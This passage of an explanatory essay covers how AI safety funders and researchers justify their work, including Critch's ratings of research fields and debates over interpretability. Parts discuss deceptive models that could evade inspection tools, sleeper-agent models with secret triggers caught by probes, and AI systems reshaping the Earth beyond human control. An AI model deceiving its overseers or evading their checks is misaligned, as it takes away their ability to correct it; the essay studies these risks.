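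The one clear sign of an earlier diagram within this circle is a plan by Leverage Research, a non-profit research organisation, which a participant in Aird's thread already called old in 2020. Together with Gloor's documents, it suggests that some people in and around effective altruism reasoned this way before 2018 but didn't make much of it. After 2018, they began to publish their theories, teach others to write them, and in at least one case require a short one from applicants for funding.

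The dates are uncertain, partly because private documents are harder to find years later than public posts and forms. Gloor's would be unknown if he had not mentioned them in a comment. The 2021 form shows that the fund was asking its question by then, but the question may be older. In November 2018, the new managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations for reducing existential risk, invited anyone with an "x-risk or far-future focused project" to apply, according to the *EA Funds* announcement. The invitation did not mention how a project would achieve its effect, but the application form may have asked.

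### Where funders ask for evidence

Funders in neighbouring fields can ask for evidence as well as an account of how the work will have an impact. EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, also has funds for global development and animal welfare. According to EA Funds, the managers of both use their own judgement, along with scientific evidence for the development fund and an organisation's track record for the animal fund. The Strategic Animal Funding Circle, a group of donors, asks for more in a call on the EA Forum. Applicants should show results through metrics, internal data or externally backed models, and supply studies or data indicating that the programme works. Their work should also have the potential to be more cost-effective than campaigns that persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

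A funder can set such a standard because earlier campaigns have produced results to compare with. The Long-Term Future Fund told donors on Manifund, a website for funding projects, that it could not do this because organisations working on the long-term future must rely on proxies, such as whether the public has become more supportive or researchers are making progress. It said there is "no robust way of knowing" whether success on these proxies improves the long-term future, and listed this among the reasons a donor might give elsewhere.

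A safety group could still provide some evidence, such as showing that a developer had used its last test. Glade's slides describe the Fish Welfare Initiative, a charity that tests the links in its best-guess theory on a small scale and expands only once they seem to hold. The hypothetical team could do the same for the middle links in its theory by asking one developer's staff to run an early version of its test.

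### Has anyone compared the stories with results?

Between 2017 and 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000, according to EA Funds. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a former manager cites the fund's payout reports and grants database as the documentation of its impact. Such records can show whom the fund paid and why its managers expected the work to help. To check those expectations, someone would have to ask some years later whether the people the applicant had in mind used the result.

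Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* reports that the organisation, which advises donors, evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund as a whole in 2023 and decided to rely on it for its recommendations on global catastrophic risks. That evaluation shows donors whether the fund's decisions seemed sound to a careful outsider, which is different from checking each applicant's predictions against what happened.

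The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a mechanism that looks closer to a check. According to its *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, about twenty volunteers have a combined budget of roughly $10 million for speculation grants. Each volunteer's budget changes as what the fund calls "impact futures" settle, which gives them a reason to choose carefully. According to the older application form, speculation grants can settle in the next round, and a round takes six to eight months. After so short a time, the settlement can reflect little more than early progress and other evaluators' opinions of the project. It could show that a team never produced its test, but probably not that developers ignored a test the team did produce.

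In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund stepped back and closed it. They explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that donors had trusted them personally to use the money as intended. EA Funds announced a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on 11 August (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). Its full-time team makes grants, typically below $150,000 for new projects, mostly in AI safety and governance. EA Funds tells donors in its own *Transformative AI Fund* that the team sees thousands of applications and tracks their outcomes. The team has promised public reports, quarterly at first, that include an assessment of impact. The first is due before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the new fund.

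Those reports could be the first regular comparison of this kind, depending on what the team counts as impact. The comparison will be statistically difficult, because the team expects most grants to achieve little or nothing and a few great successes to make up for the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that one grant in fifty is a great success. A reviewer who followed up thirty grants chosen at random would have about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of finding no successes, and might then wrongly conclude that the fund had failed. The old fund's 820 grants would include about sixteen successes, so someone would need to follow up most of the grants to learn whether the successful applicants had described the route by which they succeeded.

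None of these funders appears to have published such a comparison. The material for one exists, since applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund have been writing plans for impact on its forms since at least 2021. The fund also already requires applicants to let it publish its reviewers' numerical evaluations in anonymous form.

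## How did Andrew Critch rate AI research areas by their effect on coordination?

In November 2020 Andrew Critch, a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published scores for ten fields of AI research, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's reviewers score single applications. He rated how much a contribution to each field would help humanity survive advanced AI, and explained his reasons. Most of his highest scores went to fields that help people hold companies and machines to account. He gave preference learning 1 out of 10, although he expected this to offend some readers.

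The scores grew out of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a longer 2020 report that Critch wrote with David Krueger of the Université de Montréal. ARCHES describes how each of 29 technical research directions could reduce existential risk and how it could backfire. For example, tools for seeing inside an AI system could let developers notice before release that the system is dangerous. But engineers could also use such tools to build much more complex systems, and the tools might then fail on the most powerful ones. These accounts amount to theories of impact, though most describe what could happen without estimating how likely it is. Critch and Krueger called their method "highly rudimentary" and declined to rank the directions.

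### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger wanted an account of the danger that did not require machines to surpass people at everything. They called an AI system "prepotent" if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed that they should.

Such a system could be quite narrow. A virus can kill a large animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, without being more intelligent than the animal. Similarly, an AI system might be prepotent if it copied itself and used up resources quickly enough, if it was extremely good at persuading nations to give up control of their resources, or if it did better research and engineering than all the world's experts together.

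People need a particular range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, whereas engineers can already build machines that work under the sea and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore make it unlivable for people but not for machines. Critch and Krueger concluded that a prepotent system would probably cause human extinction if nobody made an effort to prevent it. They did not estimate how much effort would be enough.

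A collection of systems can also be prepotent. In one of their scenarios, companies run entirely by software start in finance or manufacturing and later move into mining and oil. Eventually they can keep an economy growing without human workers or customers. People then have nothing to offer in trade, and the economy's pollution or resource use could kill them. No developer in the scenario has built a prepotent system or made a decision that was clearly the mistake.

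### How many humans, how many systems?

Critch and Krueger described the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more AI systems. They sorted delegation first by the number of humans involved, then by the number of AI systems.

- **Single/single:** one traveller asks one assistant to book a flight.
- **Single/multi:** one manager runs a warehouse with a fleet of robots.
- **Multi/single:** the residents of a town share one system that divides up its budget.
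- **Multi/multi:** rival firms trade shares through competing programs.

A company or ministry counts as one human if it is organised well enough for a system to treat it as a single person. For each kind of delegation, Critch and Krueger looked for research that would help people understand what a system will do, tell it what they want, and regain control when the first two fail.

They wrote that most of the technical work people cited as relevant to AI catastrophes concerned single/single delegation, a situation they thought would not last. Once one person can safely delegate important work to one powerful system, they argued, outsiders will want a share of control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have a financial reason to sell copies, and rival groups will try to reproduce it. There would soon be many people and many systems.

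Multi/multi delegation can go wrong even if every system does what its owner wants. Their example was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a dramatic fall in the American stock market that they attributed to interactions between competing firms' trading algorithms. As a reason for optimism, they cited the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments signed it only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem in 1973. They didn't decide which precedent was the better guide, but they recommended preparing technical solutions for the multi/multi case before anyone needed them.

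This reasoning led Critch and Krueger to separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Research on the single/single case should help researchers who later study more complicated cases, but companies could cause harm if they release products based on it before anyone understands those cases. Critch and Krueger devoted twelve of their 29 directions to the single/single case and only four to multi/multi, so they were less worried about people studying the single/single case than about companies deploying the results too early.

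In *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the report, Critch said he thought existential risk was most likely to come from the harm that competing AI systems and their owners do to everyone else, in areas where industry has no incentive to prevent it. He also asked people who worry about extinction not to get angry with researchers who work on unfair lending algorithms. He said both groups were fighting the same problem, computer science's habit of describing only the benefits of its work.

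### The ten scores

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a long post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, supplied the ranking that the earlier report had avoided. He scored established fields, in which people were already publishing, on three things:

- **Helpfulness** is how much a contribution would help prevent an existential catastrophe, given everyone who is likely to use it. Results that companies would mostly apply in harmful ways therefore lower a field's score.
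- **Educational value** is how much a researcher who cares about existential risk would learn by working in the field.
- **Neglect** is how far technical progress falls short of what he thought necessary. A field can be fashionable and still score high.

Critch scored neglect for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030. The table gives his scores out of 10, with the fields grouped by the simplest kind of delegation they apply to. "Zero" means the field can apply to systems with no human involved.

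| Field | What researchers try to do | Humans/systems | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keep systems reliable in conditions that differ from their training | Zero/single | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Work out the mathematics of agents and their decisions | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several systems to interact, using rewards | Zero/multi | 2 | 4 | 0 |
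| Preference learning | Learn what people want in a form that can guide a system | Single/single | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stop a system doing damage while it pursues a task | Single/single | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Design how people and machines work together | Single/single | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable to people | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 2 |
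| Fairness | Make the decisions of learning systems fair | Multi/single | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Design algorithms for group decisions, such as voting | Multi/single | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do | Multi/multi | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The average helpfulness score rises with the number of people involved, from 2.0 for the three fields with no human to 4.75 for the four with one human and one system and 7.0 for the three with many humans. Critch didn't calculate these averages, but he said his list ran roughly toward more important problems. The pattern reflects his opinion and is not independent evidence for it. He called the scores "entirely subjective", said he had deferred to nobody else's judgement, and said about half his motive for writing was worry that single/single alignment work was inadequate.

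He also said that the problems became more neglected along the list, but his field scores do not follow that pattern. The 2020 neglect scores average 5.0 for fields with no human, 4.0 for single/single fields and 5.0 for fields with many humans. Agent foundations, which involves no human, is the most neglected field, and fairness is among the least neglected.

Interpretability is the clear exception to the pattern in helpfulness. It is a single/single field, yet it scores 8, the same as accountability. Critch saw three benefits in it. Developers would misjudge their own systems less often, outsiders could hold a system's designers responsible for how it reasons before it does any damage, and rival companies or countries could cooperate more easily if they could see how each other's systems worked. He thought the third, which is really a multi/multi benefit, might prove the most important.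 Moving interpretability to the group with many humans would make that group's average 7.25 and lower the single/single average to about 3.7. The pattern would then be much clearer, which suggests that he was scoring fields by whether their results help people who don't trust one another.

Critch gave side-effect research a moderate 4 because it mostly tries to prevent accidents, where a system fails its own user. He cared more about harm to outsiders, especially harm that two systems cause jointly, because damage is easier to punish by law when there is one culprit. He credited fairness research with getting computer scientists to think about society as a whole. He also expected arguments about fairness to work against a small group gaining too much power, since it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving it a say. He gave human-robot interaction a 6 mainly because the work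 forces researchers to think about real people, and he would have liked most of the AI field to move into it.

Critch justified accountability's score of 8 by comparing technology companies with drug companies. A company that wants to develop a synthetic virus must show that it can handle one safely, follow set procedures and accept outside audits. In 2020 a technology company could develop any algorithm it liked on its own premises. Critch hoped that researchers who had become uncomfortable with opaque AI systems would also become uncomfortable with opaque AI companies.

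Critch gave agent foundations 3 for helpfulness and 8 for educational value, the highest educational score of the ten areas. He thought that targeted work in it could be extremely helpful, but that others could use the same insights to manipulate public opinion or build a dangerous decision-making system. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong and comments as Raemon, pointed out that a field that does little and a field that could do much good and much harm get similar scores in the table. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to work in agent foundations, because a careful researcher can choose which uses to work on.

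A project can also belong to two fields with different scores. Another commenter, Sammy Martin, was studying how learning agents behave when they vote. His work belonged to both multi-agent reinforcement learning, which scored 2, and computational social choice, which scored 7. Critch had exempted research on cooperation from his harshest remarks about multi-agent reinforcement learning. A newcomer who read only the scores could reject a project because of the field it was classified under.

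### From a research result to a rule

Critch's main theory of impact applies to all the fields he favoured. A governance demand, in his usage, is social or political pressure on AI developers to produce or avoid some effect on society, such as "AI should be fair" or "AI should not lead to human extinction". He cited Twitter's decision to maintain a policy protecting elections and other civic processes, which he saw as a response to pressure from its employees and the public. Customers who want a better product create a different kind of demand. Research helps turn a governance demand into a rule in roughly these steps.

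1. **Researchers anticipate a demand.** They guess what people will want from AI developers in the next 10 to 30 years and begin working on the technical problem behind it.
2. **They publish partial solutions.** The papers show honestly how far a developer could meet the demand. Critch warned against exaggerating the results, because false claims of feasibility would make true ones harder to believe.
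3. **The demand becomes legitimate.** Lawmakers and professional bodies usually want a requirement to look technically achievable before they adopt it. Once solutions exist, people can expect it to become a legal or professional standard.
4. **A company fulfils it.** By doing so, the company provides further evidence that the demand is reasonable, and may have to break ranks with rivals who say that it is impossible.

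Suppose the public wants companies to explain why a powerful system made a decision. If the method for doing this is ten years away, every company can say that nobody knows how, and a minister who is not an engineer will find it hard to disagree. If a university group has a method that nearly works, that excuse is much weaker. The research has changed what the minister can ask for, even if no company uses the group's code.

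Critch thought this was the most important kind of work a computer scientist could do for existential safety. In his view, research on fairness and interpretability met existing demands, while computational social choice would meet a future one. He made these judgments in 2020, so they don't establish whether lawmakers later asked for what these fields could offer.

The theory assumes that missing techniques hold back regulation. Koen Holtman, a commenter who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted this. Makers of medical devices, including diagnostic devices with AI, must document each stage of development and quality control. A regulator audits the records and can keep the product off the market. Holtman argued that governments could impose the same duties on companies that build powerful AI without any advance in interpretability, fairness or accountability research. He therefore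 ranked those three fields lower and research on keeping AI systems open to correction higher, since he saw no alternative to the latter.

Holtman's example shows that some oversight needs no new science, but not that the oversight would work. An auditor reading a medical scanner's records knows fairly well what a safe scanner does, but would know less about what to look for in the records of a system that nobody can interpret. So research might do little to get a law passed but a lot to make it effective. Critch's account is about how rules get passed, and he gave no case in which a technical result decided whether a rule passed. William_S, another commenter, asked him for more detailed examples of future demands that a lack of research would hold up.

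Daniel Filan objected that Critch wrote as if governance demands were generally good, whereas Filan thought many of them would be unjust or useless. Established companies often capture their regulators, who then go easy on them and hard on newcomers. Other rules come from people who know little about an activity and dislike it. Filan had a similar doubt about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which Critch had praised as a first step toward controlling technology companies. He thought giving a larger group some say over companies would probably help existential safety, but that how the group made its decisions mattered more than its size.

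Critch replied that he valued the GDPR because it had started governments deciding what companies may do with data, and that the law could be improved later. He valued fairness research for the same reason and did not much mind that it had not settled on the best definition of fairness. But he agreed that researchers should support only demands that really are legitimate. This adds a step to his chain, since someone must first work out which demands would reduce existential risk.

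### Why did preference learning get 1 out of 10?

A few months earlier, Critch and Krueger had presented preference learning more favorably, as a way to avoid unknowingly releasing a powerful system whose goals differ from its makers'. They called alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI into society. They also warned that good single/single solutions might make rival developers more willing to release dangerous systems, and Critch gave that warning much more weight in the November post.

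Critch argued that companies will fund research into people's preferences anyway, because it is profitable to understand customers just well enough to sell them products and get them to click on advertisements. An extra contribution therefore mostly brings products out sooner. He said alignment research in general would likewise speed the release of powerful systems, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties about their use. He gave out-of-distribution robustness a 1 on similar grounds.

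Critch considered two ways in which alignment might still help. It could serve as a metaphor for making the global effects of AI compatible with human survival, but the metaphor leaves out the interactions among many parties that he thought most dangerous. People could also use aligned systems to make the world safer directly, which he described as "essentially aiming to take over the world". He still thought the field was worth learning about and gave it 4 for educational value.

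Paul Christiano disputed the claim about speed. He was lead author on a 2017 paper about training AI systems from human preferences, which Critch listed as an example of the field's educational work. It seemed to him that Critch assumed companies release a system when its reliability reaches a fixed level. Christiano thought it more plausible that they weigh reliability against other qualities, such as how fast the system runs.

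Suppose a system starts at 4 out of 10 for both reliability and speed, and both scores rise by one point a year. A piece of safety research then adds one point to reliability.

| Company's rule for release | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Release when reliability reaches 7 | After 3 years, reliability 7 | After 2 years, reliability 7 |
| Release when reliability and speed add up to 14 | After 3 years, reliability 7 | After 2½ years, reliability 7.5 |

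Under the first rule, the research makes the released system no safer and the treaty negotiators lose a year. Under the second, they lose half a year and the public gets a more reliable product. Critch confirmed that he held something close to the first view. He replied that reliability dominates real release decisions so much that he could treat it as roughly the only factor. Neither man offered evidence about how companies decide, although a researcher could study this by asking them.

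Christiano also thought Critch had left out the ordinary case for alignment. AI systems might come to pursue things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if the systems are much more competent than people. This would happen less often if developers had better control over what their systems try to do, which Christiano called "a direct path for impact". He also thought people could use aligned AI for safety without taking over the world, for example to help them negotiate or draft agreements.

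A commenter called Nisan wrote that Critch's argument would be right if alignment were easy enough that any product able to pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits would also be safe enough not to end the world. Nisan doubted this. If a company would release a badly aligned system anyway, research that improves the alignment makes the release less dangerous, and that gain has to be weighed against the lost time. Better techniques might also strengthen the demand that companies not sell products that do things nobody wants.

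Rohin Shah, who had co-written one of the preference-learning papers on Critch's list, took this last idea further. He argued that most governance demands will be for AI systems to have some property that people can describe in words but not in code, such as fairness. Developers would have to train a system toward the right behaviour, which is close to preference learning, and then make sure that it behaves that way in new situations, which is out-of-distribution robustness. Shah expected the combination to work within ten years for one demand, that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

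This is the strongest objection, because it applies Critch's own theory of impact and arrives at high scores for the two fields he scored lowest. Critch does not appear to have answered Shah or Nisan in the discussion. He could have replied that companies will develop these techniques without help, so extra work on them would do little to legitimise any demand. That would explain a low score for preference learning in 2020, when he rated its neglect at 1, but not his remark that alignment research in general is unhelpful.

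Critch's treatment of interpretability is hard to reconcile with his argument about speed. He expected interpretability to become a crucial bottleneck in many companies' product development. Removing it would bring products out sooner, which was his objection to preference learning. He may have thought that the gain in cooperation and accountability outweighed the lost time, but he did not compare the two.

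### Would aligned systems be enough?

Critch expected that if researchers learned how to make any AI system serve its user, companies would sell this capability widely, for the money and because hoarding it would look antisocial. He thought society would then become much more complicated and events would move too quickly for people to follow, so algorithms would have to hold other algorithms accountable for their combined effect on human wellbeing. He considered existing laws better than most replacements that computer scientists propose, but not yet developed enough for such an economy. He wanted people to work on computational social choice in advance, because if they left it to future AI systems, they would have no way to check whether the answers were reasonable.

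Christiano thought existing institutions could do more of this work, because a firm or government can use an aligned system just as a person can, and systems representing different people can deal with one another through markets and elections. If the institutions are not good enough, he thought people should improve them directly or make AI better at tasks that help guide society. He was surprised that Critch, from a similar starting point, turned to computational social choice, because he did not think computer scientists were the best people for either job.

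Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant amplifies each person separately without making society as a whole healthier, and might even speed up a process that ends badly. He argued that an AI system also has to fit into society, meaning that outsiders can see what it is doing, that it benefits them and that it is fair. He expected people to fight over what the systems were doing if they lacked these features. He thought developers should build in these features from the start, because otherwise existential risk would not fall to a tolerable level, such as below 3 or 1 per cent. In 2024 he returned to the subject in an essay on why technical safety work needs a model of society.

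Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, restated the disagreement in a form that shows what it depends on. She distinguished progress in AI capability, in aligning one system with one user, and in aligning all systems with society. If the second kind of progress lags behind capability, AI serves nobody. If only the third lags, a small group may gain absolute power, or factions may go to war. Which problem deserves more work then depends on several things:

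- how quickly each kind of progress would come without extra effort;
- how hard each problem is;
- whether people can make headway on aligning systems with society before they can align one system with one user;
- how bad life would be for people outside the small group.

Kosoy was not convinced that the third kind should be the main focus and asked for arguments about these quantities. Critch referred her to a new post with stories in which interactions among many parties lead to extinction. He wrote that most of the probability he assigned to human extinction from advanced AI came from such failures. Stories like these can show that a danger is possible, but Kosoy had asked how large it was compared with the alternatives.

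Beliefs about the pace of AI also affect these ratings. In Arnold's reading, Critch expected powerful AI to arrive in many smaller pieces, with the danger coming from their interactions. Researchers in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older organisation that works on the mathematics of aligning AI, tended to expect that the first successful project would gain an overwhelming advantage, which would leave most of Critch's higher-scoring fields little time to matter. A commenter, Ofer, suggested that Critch would rate the single/single fields higher if he came to expect a sudden jump in capability. Shah put the risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at 10 per cent if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing about it. He thought he might agree with Critch about how strongly companies want aligned systems, but be much more optimistic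 about how well ordinary governance would cope.

### The forecasts for 2030

Critch expected all ten fields to become less neglected between 2020 and 2030, with the average neglect score falling from 4.6 to 2.8. The largest drops, of four points each, are in interpretability and multi-agent reinforcement learning. He expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to grow because it is useful for training learning algorithms. Agent foundations falls by only one point, to 7. He estimated that the small staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute produced about half of the world's progress in that field, and he saw little growth in it at universities.

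The forecasts change which fields look attractive. Critch did not combine his scores, which have no units, but multiplying helpfulness by neglect, as in the effective altruists' method of comparing problems, gives a rough ranking. For 2020, accountability comes first with 56, interpretability second with 48 and computational social choice third with 35. With the 2030 neglect scores and the same helpfulness scores, accountability still leads with 40 and computational social choice is second with 28. Interpretability falls to 16, level with side-effect minimisation and behind agent foundations and human-robot interaction. A student who began a doctorate in interpretability in 2020 because of the table would therefore have entered a field whose advantage Critch expected to shrink.

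Counting papers is not enough to check these forecasts, because Critch's neglect score measures progress against what is needed, and the need grows as AI becomes more powerful. A field could publish ten times as much and still be further behind. Critch also set the 2015 and 2020 scores himself, so we don't know how another expert would have scored those years. It would be fairer to have a group of researchers apply his definitions in 2030 without seeing his numbers.

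Critch expected companies to pay for interpretability research because it would speed up their own development, and said he might become less enthusiastic about it if most of the work came to serve commercial or military goals. In 2020 he still considered the field a "pretty robustly safe and valuable career move", especially for researchers who kept existential safety in mind.

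## What happened when interpretability research was asked how it would help?

Critch recommended interpretability for three benefits. By 2022 people were offering many more. That year Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which contains 19 arguments he had heard for why the work would reduce existential risk. He wrote it in one to three hours, in a personal capacity, and called its thoughts scattered and early.

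Nanda mainly had in mind mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out the algorithms inside a neural network from its parts. Training automatically sets billions of numbers in a network, so its makers can run and measure it without knowing how it reaches an answer. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that represent something (such as a person's name), and for circuits, which are the connections through which features produce an output.

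Nanda admitted that his 19 theories overlapped and that he had not thought hard about how to divide them. They fall roughly into five kinds. The last column shows how a small discussion group ranked them.

| Kind | Theory | How it would help | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research insight | Force-multiplier on alignment research | Researchers see why a model misbehaves, so they progress faster | 1 |
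| | Evidence on threat models | Researchers find real examples of a feared failure, or look and find none | 4 |
| | Better prediction of future systems | Researchers learn laws of how models change as they grow | 7 |
| | Forecasting discontinuities | Researchers see a sudden jump in ability coming | 11 |
| | "Epistemic learned helplessness" | Understanding black boxes must surely help somehow | 15 |
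| Checking | Auditing for deception | Developers catch a model that only pretends to be aligned | 2 |
| | Auditing | Developers check a finished model and release it only if they are confident in it | 3 |
| | Intervening on training | Developers notice trouble early and stop or restart the run | 6 |
| | Training AIs to interpret other AIs | Trusted systems inspect more powerful ones | 9 |
| Better training | Informed oversight | When AI systems help to train stronger ones, people check each step | 5 |
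| | Improving human feedback | People reward a model for its reasons as well as its answers | 8 |
| | Eliciting latent knowledge | Training favours models with short internal explanations, which are less likely to be imitating a person's beliefs | 10 |
| | Tools in the loss function | The score that training optimises includes a reading from the tool | 13 |
| Other people | Norm setting | Companies come to expect such checks of one another | 12 |
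| | Cultural shift 1 | Engineers understand failures better | 14 |
| | Cultural shift 2 | Engineers notice how little they understand | 16 |
| | Enabling regulation | Regulators write better rules because they can audit | 18 |
| | Enabling coordination | Rivals trust one another because they can inspect one another's systems | 19 |
| Avoiding agents | Microscope AI | People learn from a model's internals and never deploy it | 17 |

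Nanda asked readers not to take the ranking seriously, since the participants had scored each theory out of 10 off the cuff. Still, the participants clearly favoured uses that researchers and developers could carry out themselves. The average rank is 5.0 for checking, 7.6 for research insight, 9.0 for better training and 15.8 for theories that work through other people. The group put helping rivals cooperate last, though Critch had thought it might prove the most important benefit of interpretability.

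### Does it help to audit a finished model?

Auditing a finished model was the most disputed of the highly rated theories. Nanda was much keener on it than the others in the group, who preferred to use interpretability tools during training. The two sides disagreed about whether a model could learn to evade the tools.

Rohin Shah, who had defended preference learning against Critch, also preferred training, but for a different reason. Commenting on the list, he argued that if an audited model is fine, it would have been fine without the audit, and that if it would kill people, its developer holds it back and another developer with worse tools or less care releases a similar one.

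Shah saw one way an audit could still help. The developer could use the result to convince everyone else. For that to work, people would have to be unsure beforehand how dangerous AI was, the tools would have to produce evidence that convinced most of them, and the time gained would have to make the difference. Using the tools in training requires only that the model was heading toward deception, which the case for audits also assumes, and that the tools get rid of it.

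If each of Shah's conditions has probability 0.6, as in the earlier worked example, then for a model heading toward deception the audit helps with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22, and the training tool helps with probability 0.6. Shah pointed out that the number of links isn't all that matters. If the training tool had only a 0.2 chance of removing the deception, the two routes would be about equally likely to help.

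Nanda had called an audit a "Mulligan", golfers' slang for a free second shot. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, replied that a developer who doesn't understand what went wrong will probably get the same result on a second attempt at building a safe AI. He thought audits suited developers who already had good reason to expect a safe model and wanted quality control. Another commenter said that if every major developer had the tools, one with a long lead would have time to try again, and one that kept finding the same fault could warn its rivals about the training method. Shah agreed.

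On 26 March 2023 Shah added a note saying that his comment had undersold auditing. He reasoned that if rivals know a developer audits its models deeply, they worry less that it will release something risky, and so have less reason to race. He had no strong opinion on how such effects would play out, but he thought they were important. The note did not change his original argument about the audited model itself. The benefit he had missed comes from other people knowing about the audit, so it is a version of the coordination theory that Nanda's group had ranked last.

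### Segerie's critique

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023) answered Nanda's list item by item. Segerie had taught interpretability and now thought he had steered too many students into it. He noted that 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of one advanced training course that June were on interpretability.

His most common objection, which he applied to eight of the 19 theories, was that other methods would reach the same goal more directly. People who audited models for bad behaviour did so by talking to the models, and interpretability had not helped anyone find the prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. On setting norms, he cited a survey paper with 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, none of which mentioned interpretability. He thought a recent public statement on AI risk had already produced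 more coordination than interpretability probably ever would.

Segerie also thought the field explained discoveries that other people had already made. Nanda's example of better prediction was induction heads, parts of a language model that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They appear abruptly during training, which suggests that models can gain abilities suddenly. Segerie replied that researchers had seen the jump by measuring the model's performance, for instance on copying a random series of words. Looking inside the model showed only that the heads appeared at the same time.

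Segerie drew on the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who had described eight levels of interpretability tools. Only the top two would offer some way to counter deception, and Segerie thought the field had reached the second level. He also cited Hubinger's point that a deceptive model need not be planning anything while people inspect it, just as a factory robot need not be planning for life in a jungle. He did not think researchers could list all of a model's features and pick out the dangerous ones, because a feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that warns people about guns.

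Segerie was gentler on the theory that Nanda's group liked best, that interpretability could speed up alignment research. He accepted it, but only if the other theories worked, and he rejected almost all of them. He also thought the field could do harm by making AI systems more powerful, giving developers a false sense of control, and helping companies look more careful than they were. He argued that if the research ever became useful, researchers would not be able to publish it safely. He thought its best use was attracting newcomers to AI safety.

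Richard Ngo, a researcher who works on AI safety and governance, objected to the whole style of argument, because nobody can describe the uses of a breakthrough before making it. Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, argued more narrowly that Segerie's objections applied to any technique for building aligned models, so Segerie should have attacked alignment research in general. Shah saw interpretability as a bet on new capabilities that other safety methods could build on. He gave the example of debate, in which AI systems criticise one another's arguments. If a tool could show which topics a model was considering internally, the debaters could criticise its reasoning as well as its answer. He admitted it was unclear how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination.

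Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, agreed with Segerie about mechanistic work. He thought it would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, which to him meant understanding about 90 per cent of what training had put into almost any randomly chosen part of a model. He estimated that one of the field's best-known results, on how an image model detects curves, had probably captured well under 10 per cent by this measure. For a model with a trillion parameters, he expected the full explanation to run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He thought broader methods, which start from the model's overall behaviour rather than its smallest parts, had a clearer route to being useful.

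### Segerie grades his own claims

Around January 2025, Segerie reviewed his critique and rated how likely each claim was to have been right. The table shows a selection.

| Claim in 2023 | Chance he had been right | His reason in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor guide to future systems | Over 90% | He knew of no reliable prediction that had come from it |
| Reverse-engineering whole models has no clear way forward | Over 90% | The most interesting circuit anyone had found was still roughly the one he had discussed in 2023 |
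| Learning from a model's internals ("microscope AI") is of little use | 70–90% | He allowed one impressive exception, in chess |
| The field gives a false sense of control | 70–90% | People still oversold its results |
| Other methods usually do the job better | 30–70% | He still thought so, but was not confident that it would last |
| Detecting deception this way is out of reach | 30–70% | "Out of reach" was a little too strong |
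| Researchers cannot list a model's features | 30–70% | A new technique had worked better than he expected |
| Successful work would help make AI more powerful | 10–30% | It had not done so to any great extent |
| Such research is too dangerous to publish | Under 10% | Useful results probably wouldn't add much to AI's power |

The new technique was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally each feature means one thing. Segerie was surprised by how well it worked, but he listed several problems. The features accounted for only about 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, and a model rebuilt from them would perform very poorly. Because of the cost, researchers had applied the method to Anthropic's mid-sized model but not its largest. The method could also miss dangers.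 If someone trained a model to misbehave when a secret trigger appears in its input, and then built the set of features from text without the trigger, he expected no feature for deception to turn up.

He kept his objection about the false sense of control partly because Stephen Casper, another critic of the field, had reported that at least one policy memo called AI safety advocates silly. The memo's argument was that researchers had already solved mechanistic interpretability.

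The central claim was that other methods do better, and Segerie still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat the ordinary alternatives on a realistic task with a goal other than interpretability itself. The first major demonstrations of deception had come from prompting models and watching what they did. But he had become more hopeful about using a model's internals to control it. In an Anthropic experiment that especially surprised him, probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when triggered. He wanted to know whether probes would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful.

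These grades are one man's assessment of his own work. By then he had moved from technical research to coordination, so he had some reason to find the general advice sound. He still gave about half of the claims in the table less than a clear pass.

### What did interpretability contribute to an audit?

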